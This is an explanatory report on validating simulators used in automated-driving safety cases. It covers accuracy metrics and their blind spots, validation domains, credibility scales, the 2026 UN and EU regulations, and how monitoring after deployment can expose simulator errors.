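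Each measure also has its own weakness. Adding 2 m to every simulated distance leaves the correlation unchanged, because the formula subtracts the averages. A simulator with a correlation of 1 could therefore show a car stopping 1 m before an obstacle that the real car would have hit. Ciuffo and colleagues print the formula with an absolute value in the numerator, which also hides negative correlations. If the simulated car steers left whenever the real one steers right by the same amount, the true correlation is −1, but their version gives 1.

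The root-mean-square error (RMSE) can be small even when a few errors are dangerous. Suppose a simulator reproduces 95 of 100 clearance measurements exactly and overestimates the other five by 0.5 m. The RMSE is √(5 × 0.5² / 100) ≈ 0.11 m. If the real clearance in one of those five cases is −0.3 m, meaning contact, the simulated clearance is +0.2 m and the test passes.

The maximum error would be 0.5 m in that case, which is a better warning. But the maximum error can also be large for a harmless reason. If two recordings of a car travelling at 20 m/s are misaligned in time by 0.1 s, the car's position appears to be wrong by 2 m.

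Engineers therefore align the recordings first, which can hide a real fault. In the method that Ciuffo and colleagues describe, both clocks start when the signal first reaches a set value. If the real brakes respond 0.3 s later than the simulated ones, and engineers align the runs when deceleration reaches 1 m/s², the delay disappears from the comparison, although it adds 6 m to the stopping distance. Aligning the runs at the brake command would preserve the delay.

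Lidar comparisons have a similar problem. Engineers can divide the area around the car into cells and mark each as free or occupied. One suggested measure divides the number of occupied cells in simulation by the number in reality. This ratio can be a perfect 1 even if a simulated pedestrian is in the wrong place.

For a collision test, the most useful comparison is the signed difference between the smallest clearance in the simulated run and in the real run, because it shows whether the simulator overestimates clearance and by how much.

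### Tests on repeated runs

When engineers have several runs of the same scenario, they can compare averages with a t-test:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) × √N / s

Here x̄ is the average of N physical runs, s is now their standard deviation, and μ₀ is the simulated value. If the absolute value of t is above a critical value, engineers reject the hypothesis that the simulator is right on average.

Suppose a simulated car always stops in 35 m, and three track runs of the real car average 36.5 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. The t statistic is 1.7, well below the critical value of 4.3 for three runs, so the simulator passes. If 30 runs had the same average and spread, t would be 5.5 against a critical value of 2.0, and the simulator would fail. The simulator's error is 1.5 m in both cases, so a developer can make a pass more likely by doing fewer track runs.

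Failing to find a difference in a few runs is therefore not evidence that the simulator is accurate. From the three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the simulator's error extends from 2.2 m too long to 5.2 m too short. To demonstrate accuracy, a developer should decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, say 1 m, and show that the whole interval is within that limit.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions instead of averages. For every value, engineers calculate the share of runs at or below it in simulation and in reality, and the test uses the largest difference between the two shares. The test can easily miss differences in rare failures, which matter most for safety. If the real car detects a pedestrian too late in 2% of runs, the simulated car never does, and their results are otherwise the same, the largest difference is 2 percentage points. With 100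 runs of each, a difference would have to be about 19 points to count as significant. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 9,200 runs of each.

NASA requires each project to set its own criteria for agreement between simulated and real results. At a minimum, the uncertainty intervals around the simulated and real averages must overlap. Imprecise measurements make this minimum easier to meet. If the average stopping distance is 35 m in simulation and 38 m in reality, the intervals overlap when each average is uncertain by ±2 m, but not when each is uncertain by ±1 m.

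### Beyond the validation domain

These comparisons apply only to the conditions in which engineers made them. Ciuffo and colleagues ask the developer to state the limits of the validation domain, for example as ranges of acceleration and steering frequency, and to say how far the intended use extends beyond them.

The validated domain is usually smaller than a list of ranges suggests. Suppose validation covers the middle 80% of drives for each of ten independent conditions, such as speed, grip and light. Only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of drives fall within all ten ranges. Separate tests of hard braking and hard cornering also don't show what happens when a car does both at once.

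Dangerous tests tend to lie outside a simulator's validation domain because engineers can't safely collect real data for them, which is also why developers simulate them. Engineers can record thousands of ordinary stops, but they can't test braking by driving a car at a real child. Track tests with dummies extend the domain, but only to situations that someone can stage.

One response is to validate the submodels separately. Engineers can validate a tyre model by pushing a real tyre past its grip limit on a test rig, without endangering anyone, and then use the model in a simulated emergency. The rig test is good evidence about the tyre, but not about how the tyre, the stability control and the driving software behave together.

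Physical reasoning can also justify some extrapolation. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s and 25 m from 20 m/s. A straight line through those two points predicts 43.75 m from 30 m/s, which is 12.5 m too short. The formula v² / 2a gives the correct 56.25 m because it is derived from the physics of constant deceleration. But it assumes that grip stays the same, and on a wet road grip can fall as speed rises.

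Ciuffo and colleagues give the lowest rating for modelling approach to models that only fit recorded data, because such models have little or no ability to extrapolate. A neural network that generates traffic or camera images purely from recordings would also get the lowest rating. Yet developers promote generative world models for situations their cars have never recorded, such as the tornado in Waymo's example.

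The developer could also add a safety margin by requiring more clearance in simulation than the largest error measured so far, but it is hard to know how much more is enough. In the earlier braking example, even twice the error measured from 20 m/s would not cover the error from 30 m/s.

Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish three questions: how accurate the model was in the comparisons, how uncertain its predictions are under the intended conditions, and whether the model is good enough for its intended use. If it is not, the developer can restrict that use. For a car, this could mean offering simulation results as safety evidence only within the validation domain and testing the remaining conditions physically. That is the most defensible choice, but it loses much of the advantage of simulating dangerous situations.

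### Keeping the evidence current

A validation result applies only to one version of the simulator and one version of the car. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that every simulator release used for certification come with a document stating its intended use, assumptions, verification methods and validation domain. For as long as the developer supports the driving system, it should also keep the data needed to repeat the runs.

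NASA also requires tracking every known defect until it is resolved and setting criteria for when a change to the real system makes the model obsolete. Such criteria could have revealed that Starliner's emulator was outdated.

### What the credibility levels measure

NASA summarises the evidence on a scale from 0 to 4. The current standard has five factors for the simulator and six for the results of a particular use. The table shows two of the simulator factors and one of the results factors.

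| Level | Verification | Validation | Match with the proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Informal checks of some features | The concept of the model suits the problem | Purpose fits, but the use is new or very different from earlier ones |
| 2 | Documented checks of all features | Key outputs agree with a similar system | Within the model's limits, moderate differences from earlier uses |
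| 3 | Rigorous checks of the complete model | All key outputs agree with the real system in a representative environment | Within the verified range, minor differences |
| 4 | Reliable checks, with all errors within requirements | All outputs agree with the real system over its full range of operation | Within the validation domain, nearly identical to earlier uses |

A simulator reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA advises against combining the factors, and so do Oberkampf and colleagues, whose model scores six elements from 0 to 3. In their example, the scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. One of the zeros means that nobody has estimated the numerical errors, which the average of 0.8 doesn't show. If managers insist on a summary, Oberkampf and colleagues recommend giving the minimum and maximum along with the average.

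Oberkampf and colleagues consider level 3 appropriate when certification depends mainly on simulation. The European guidance sets no minimum level for full credit, so the manufacturer proposes a target, justifies it and agrees it with the authority. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that toolchains are of too many kinds for a single set of accuracy thresholds.

The scores do not measure accuracy directly. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users often took a rising score to mean better predictions, and they explain why this can be wrong. Suppose engineers discover that a result depends heavily on the strength of certain welds. Their score for uncertainty rises from 0 to 1, and the decision-maker knows more about how wrong the prediction might be, but the prediction is no more accurate. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues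 describe a later version of the model as a tool for eliciting expert judgement about how complete the methods are.

A simulator's score can fall when the simulator improves. One of the European scales gives level 4 to a release nearly identical to the last one and level 2 to a release with moderate changes, so replacing a faulty brake model could lower the score.

Barbedienne and colleagues object that the American and European frameworks are "largely declarative", because they rely on what developers and suppliers report about their own work. NASA partly addresses this at level 4 of its review factor, which requires independent reviewers to reproduce the findings. The validation levels also require simulation results to agree with measurements. But the project decides what counts as agreement, so a simulator with a permitted error of 5 m could reach the same level as one with a permitted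 error of 0.5 m. An assessor therefore needs the measured errors and the permitted limits as well as the score.

### A comparison with a real car

A three-year project with nine industrial and academic partners shows how much can go wrong in collecting those measurements. The partners drove a Volvo XC90 on a test track and simulated the same five use cases to measure the gap between the two. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, asked the participants afterwards what had been difficult. Seven identified 17 challenges in a workshop, and ten answered a survey.

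Sensor failures left gaps in the data, so far fewer test cases had complete results. The simulated and real recordings used different time steps, and participants found it hard to choose a common starting point. Suppliers were reluctant to reveal their sensors' weaknesses, so their models remained a "black box" to the other partners. Track time was scarce, so the partners changed scenarios and adjusted simulations by hand, and some measurements had little or no documentation.

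One participant said that the small number of runs per scenario made it difficult to draw statistically significant conclusions. These opinions come from a small group on one project, but they point to a practical weakness in the procedure. A developer with little track time can do only a few runs, and a t-test on so few runs is likely to find no significant difference even if the simulator is wrong.

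## Regulation and the safety case

The European guidance on checking simulators is voluntary. On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in the UN's vehicle-regulation forum agreed rules that make some of these checks compulsory. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules apply only to road vehicles, so they do not bind developers of drones and robot arms.

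### What the UN rules require of simulation

The forum adopted two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and a draft due to become UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must test their ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that collects the forum's documents.

The table lists the provisions of the GTR that matter most for simulation. From section 4 onwards, the section numbers in the UN Regulation are two higher. The descriptions follow the draft that US regulators published for comment in January, except for paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which the forum added in June.

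| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | The ADS must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" |
| 5.2.1 | Credibility of simulation, including the qualifications of the people who run it |
| 5.2.1.8.1 | Scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain |
| 5.3.3 | Safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence |
| 5.3.4 | Independent review of the safety case |
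| 6.2.1 | Assessment of the virtual test environment |
| 6.3.3 | Confirmatory tests by the assessor |

*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that the draft requires manufacturers to state their toolchains' assumptions and sources of uncertainty, document estimates of numerical error, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. Its author, London, works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and stands to gain from strict requirements.

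A manufacturer can explain a discrepancy without removing it. If its simulator understates stopping distances by 3 m, for example, the manufacturer could attribute this to worn tyres on the test car. The assessor would then have to decide whether the explanation is right and whether 3 m is acceptable. London notes that the draft set no required level of fidelity, stating only that quality should be proportionate to the risk.

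This was deliberate. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, in-service monitoring and the manufacturer's safety management system (its internal procedures for managing risk). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session report.

### Two agreements and unfinished guidance

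The two texts contain the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulations come under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) come under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement.

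A global technical regulation (GTR) has no direct effect on manufacturers. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of a GTR into national law, and to notify the forum in writing if it decides that it cannot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, twelve parties voted for GTR No. 26, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

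The treaties also determine who examines the simulation evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the GTR.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

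Manufacturers and assessors are also waiting for a guidance document on what evidence satisfies the rules. A draft from May covers frameworks for simulation credibility and creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the forum had a revised version on its agenda in November and may adopt it in March 2027. The Regulation could therefore take effect about two months before the guidance is final.

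Parts of the Regulation may need correcting. In a September paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. If a requirement on simulation had no matching assessment provision, a manufacturer would have to meet it, but the assessor would have no stated way to check it.

### Virtual tests under EU and driver-assistance rules

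The EU has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* refers to criteria for judging results from a virtual toolchain, and guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues suggests how a manufacturer can show that its toolchain is credible. Until this year, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the EU.

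In March 2026, the European Commission lifted that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), these cars may drive themselves at up to 30 km/h and must pass tests based on listed scenarios, such as stopping for a small object behind a curve. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can request extra scenarios.

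UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches the road. One annex contains specifications for physical tests, and another contains principles for assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain. The driver remains responsible throughout and so is still the last safeguard if an unsafe system passes its simulated tests, but a driverless car may have no one ready to take over.

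Governments and industry associations are also discussing virtual tests for other vehicle regulations. At a workshop in May, most participants wanted to base the credibility rules on those for automated driving, and the group thought virtual tests should remain an alternative to physical ones. They had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

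### The American position and the objections

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly after they are on the road. Although the US voted for the GTR, NHTSA has not made it binding. On 31 July, NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification with advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

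The most detailed objections in the US consultation came from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the country. It supported adopting the GTR but criticised the simulation requirements as "extremely prescriptive", especially the demand to document the qualifications of individual employees. It wanted assessors to focus on whether a simulator's output is reliable. It also complained that the draft gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could not know when they had tested enough.

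The complaint about benchmarks is stronger than the one about qualifications, because a manufacturer that has to keep testing until an assessor is satisfied may get different answers in different countries. Staff records are a poor substitute for comparing a simulation's output with measurements, but they are relevant to mistakes that are hard to see in that output, such as entering the wrong tyre file.

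The Alliance also argued that NHTSA has no legal authority to review safety cases before deployment. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, asked for independent assessment because US manufacturers certify themselves. It warned that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA (2026), the association of US state vehicle administrators, wanted third-party review and public summaries of safety cases. It also wanted companies to keep supplementing simulation and other tests with data from real driving.

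### Simulated patients

Medical regulators faced a similar decision with automatic insulin pumps, which measure a patient's glucose level and adjust the dose. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials of the pumps' control software, but developers still had to test the software on people. In guidance from 2023, the FDA calls for more checking of a medical simulation when it has more influence on a decision or when a wrong decision could do more harm, much as NASA does.

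Patients' glucose falls too low often enough for a clinical trial to measure the rate, but fatal crashes are too rare for a track test to measure theirs. The FDA could therefore use simulation as a step towards a clinical trial that would expose many of the simulation's errors, whereas a car developer has no such test for the rarest failures.

### A small safety argument

The example below shows how simulated results can support a claim in a safety case. It concerns the car that travels at 20 m/s and has 40 m to stop.

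| Part of the argument | Statement | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On dry roads, the car stops before the obstacle in about 95% of cases or more | Real cars hit such obstacles more often |
| Simulated evidence | In 10,000 runs, the car always stopped at least 1.2 m short | The collision check has a bug, or the runs leave out obstacles that are hard to see |
| Supporting claim | The simulator overstates the clearance by at most 1.0 m in at least 95% of cases | The error is larger on roads unlike the track |
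| Physical evidence | In 59 of these runs repeated on a track, the clearance was overstated by at most 1.0 m | Engineers chose easy runs, or had already used the 59 results to calibrate the simulator |

If the simulated clearance is at least 1.2 m and the error is at most 1.0 m, the real car stops at least 0.2 m short of the obstacle. The claim is limited to 95% because 59 paired tests cannot support a much higher figure. A car that might hit one obstacle in twenty would be unacceptable on the road, so a real safety case would need far more physical evidence or a different kind of argument for this hazard.

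The argument can fail even if all the evidence in the table is correct. Suppose the developer changes the braking software after the track tests and then does the 10,000 simulated runs with the new version. The track results describe the old version, which may have braked more gently and never reached the limit of the tyres. If the simulator models tyres incorrectly at that limit, the 1.0 m bound no longer applies. An assessor could notice this only by comparing the version numbers in the two sets of records.

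The manufacturer can remove or reduce some doubts by adding evidence. To rule out a faulty collision check, engineers could place the simulated car in contact with the obstacle and confirm that the simulator reports a collision. If they chose the 59 runs at random and recorded the choice before going to the track, an assessor has less reason to suspect that they picked easy ones. Other doubts can't be removed this way. For example, nobody can list every kind of obstacle that is hard to see, so the manufacturer has to argue that its list is long enough.

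### One simulator fault behind four results

A safety case for a whole car contains many such arguments, and they may look more independent than they are. Suppose a developer presents four results for the same release:

- The car passed thousands of randomly chosen braking tests.
- A search program found no collision.
- The car avoided every collision in a set of reconstructed crashes.
- The car's real computer passed the same tests on a hardware-in-the-loop rig.

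All four tests used the earlier brake model, which leaves out a 0.3 s delay, so at 20 m/s the real car needs 6 m more to stop than any of them showed. The rig had a real computer but no real brakes, so it could not reveal the delay.

The cost of a shared fault can be calculated. Suppose that before any tests there is a 20% chance that the release is unsafe, that a safe release always passes, and that each of the four kinds of test wrongly passes an unsafe release 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong together with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The chance that a release which passed all four is unsafe is then

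0.2 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.0025%.

Now suppose that half of each test's errors come from one shared fault, which makes an unsafe release pass all four tests 5% of the time. The other errors are independent and almost never coincide, so the total probability that all four tests are wrong stays at about 5%. That is 500 times what it would be if all the errors were independent.

| Evidence | Chance that the release is unsafe |
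|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% |
| One simulated pass | 2.4% |
| Four independent passes | 0.0025% |
| Four passes with a shared fault | 1.2% |
| Four passes with a shared fault, plus one track pass | 0.4% |

With the shared fault, three additional passes only halve the remaining risk, and further tests in the same simulator would hardly reduce it. The last row assumes a rather weak track test, which misses an unsafe release 30% of the time. The track test still cuts the risk by about two-thirds because its errors do not depend on the brake model.

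These percentages are invented, and a developer would rarely know the real ones. But the developer does know which models each test used, and a safety case could list them beside every result. An assessor could then see how many claims would fail if the brake model were wrong. Paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 of the GTR, on the scope and limitations of each toolchain, covers some of this information. That would not be enough if a manufacturer described two toolchains separately without mentioning that they share a brake model.

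### Checking a proprietary toolchain

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the GTR. The Alliance has an interest in lighter assessment, but participants in the May workshop, who included industry associations, also listed auditors' skills as an open question.

Trade secrets make the task harder. The Alliance wants disclosure limited to the minimum needed for the assessment and fears that safety records could be used against manufacturers in US lawsuits. The manufacturer may not have all the information either, since suppliers often deliver models in a form that hides the equations. In October, the UK and its approval authority considered letting a supplier obtain approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle. In their paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they named the withholding of information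 and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

An assessor can test a simulator without seeing its code by choosing scenarios the manufacturer has not prepared for. The manufacturer runs them in simulation and hands over the predicted clearances before both sides go to the track, so it cannot adjust the simulator to fit the results. In April, the engineering association SAE proposed guidance that would support this by letting an assessor request evidence for missing scenarios and vary the ones already tested. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the requests would have to stay within the toolchain's capabilities.

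Testing a simulator's predictions on a track covers only the scenarios that the assessor thinks of and can stage. Inspecting the simulator's code can reveal faults that those tests would not trigger, such as a collision check that ignores thin objects. An assessor with a few weeks would do best to inspect the parts of the simulator that many safety claims depend on, and to use the track time for scenarios where the simulator predicts a result close to failure.

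The assessor's own tests may not be independent. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed stating in the guidance that confirmatory tests can be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If the assessor runs them in the manufacturer's simulator, the vehicle will pass again because the brake model still has no delay. Such a test can confirm that the manufacturer reported its simulated results honestly, but it provides no evidence about the real brakes.

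End-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, pose a further problem. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has asked the forum to consider whether these systems need special rules, because their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. If a car stops in simulation but not on the track, its manufacturer may be able to measure the discrepancy but not explain it.

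### Fixed accuracy thresholds

A fixed threshold would make assessments more consistent and give manufacturers the benchmark that the Alliance says they lack. London suggests that the UN rules set no threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its user configures it. An industry group at the standards body ASAM is developing common measures of simulation quality.

Common measures of error would be useful, but a single limit on error would not suit every test. An error of 1 m in stopping distance matters only if the car stops close to the obstacle, and the same modelling error has a larger effect at higher speeds. The table shows how much farther a car travels before stopping than simulated if the simulation uses a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² and the real road provides 10% less grip.

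| Speed | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) | 0.5 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.8 m |
| 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 9.0 m |

A limit of 1 m would be easy to meet in a car park, but on a motorway it would require knowing grip to within about 1%. Fixed thresholds are therefore most practical for narrow uses such as automated valet parking, where speed is limited and the regulation lists the scenarios.

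For general driving, regulators could require the manufacturer to show, with a stated confidence, that the simulator's error is smaller than the clearance in every simulated pass it wants to count. The permitted error would then vary with each test instead of being a fixed number, and any pass with too little clearance would need a physical test. This would work for braking distances, but not for a pedestrian whom the real car fails to detect, because the error is then the whole distance to the pedestrian.

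### What monitoring can correct after deployment

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Consumer Reports describes three layers of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends. In the US, companies already have to report some automated-driving crashes within five days and others monthly, according to NHTSA. Consumer Reports wants them to report mileage as well, because crash counts mean little without the distance driven.

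Monitoring is good at correcting assumptions about how often common events occur. In the earlier example, a developer expects a dangerous manoeuvre once in a million miles, but it is really ten times as common. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would meet it about fifty times a week instead of the expected five.

Detecting an error in the predicted rate takes much longer for fatal crashes. Suppose the safety case predicts one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the real rate is twice as high. The same fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That would take three and a half years, with about 18 fatal crashes instead of the predicted nine. The developer would have replaced the software many times by then.

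Regulators are therefore looking for earlier warnings. In October, the European Commission presented the UN group with a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when a crash and a stretch of normal driving were picked at random, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The recordings are of human drivers, and an ADS may crash in other ways. A car may also fail to record a near miss with a pedestrian it never detected.

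Reports improve a simulator only if someone uses them to check it. Under a proposed addition to the UN guidance, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence, but the analysis would not have to lead to corrective action, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is reasonable for the vehicle, since another driver may have been at fault, but the same occurrence can reveal an error in the simulator. Suppose a car stops 0.5 m behind a truck on the road but 5 m behind it in a simulation of the same event. The car may need no repair, but every simulated test that it passed with less than 4.5 m to spare, using the same models, needs to be rechecked.
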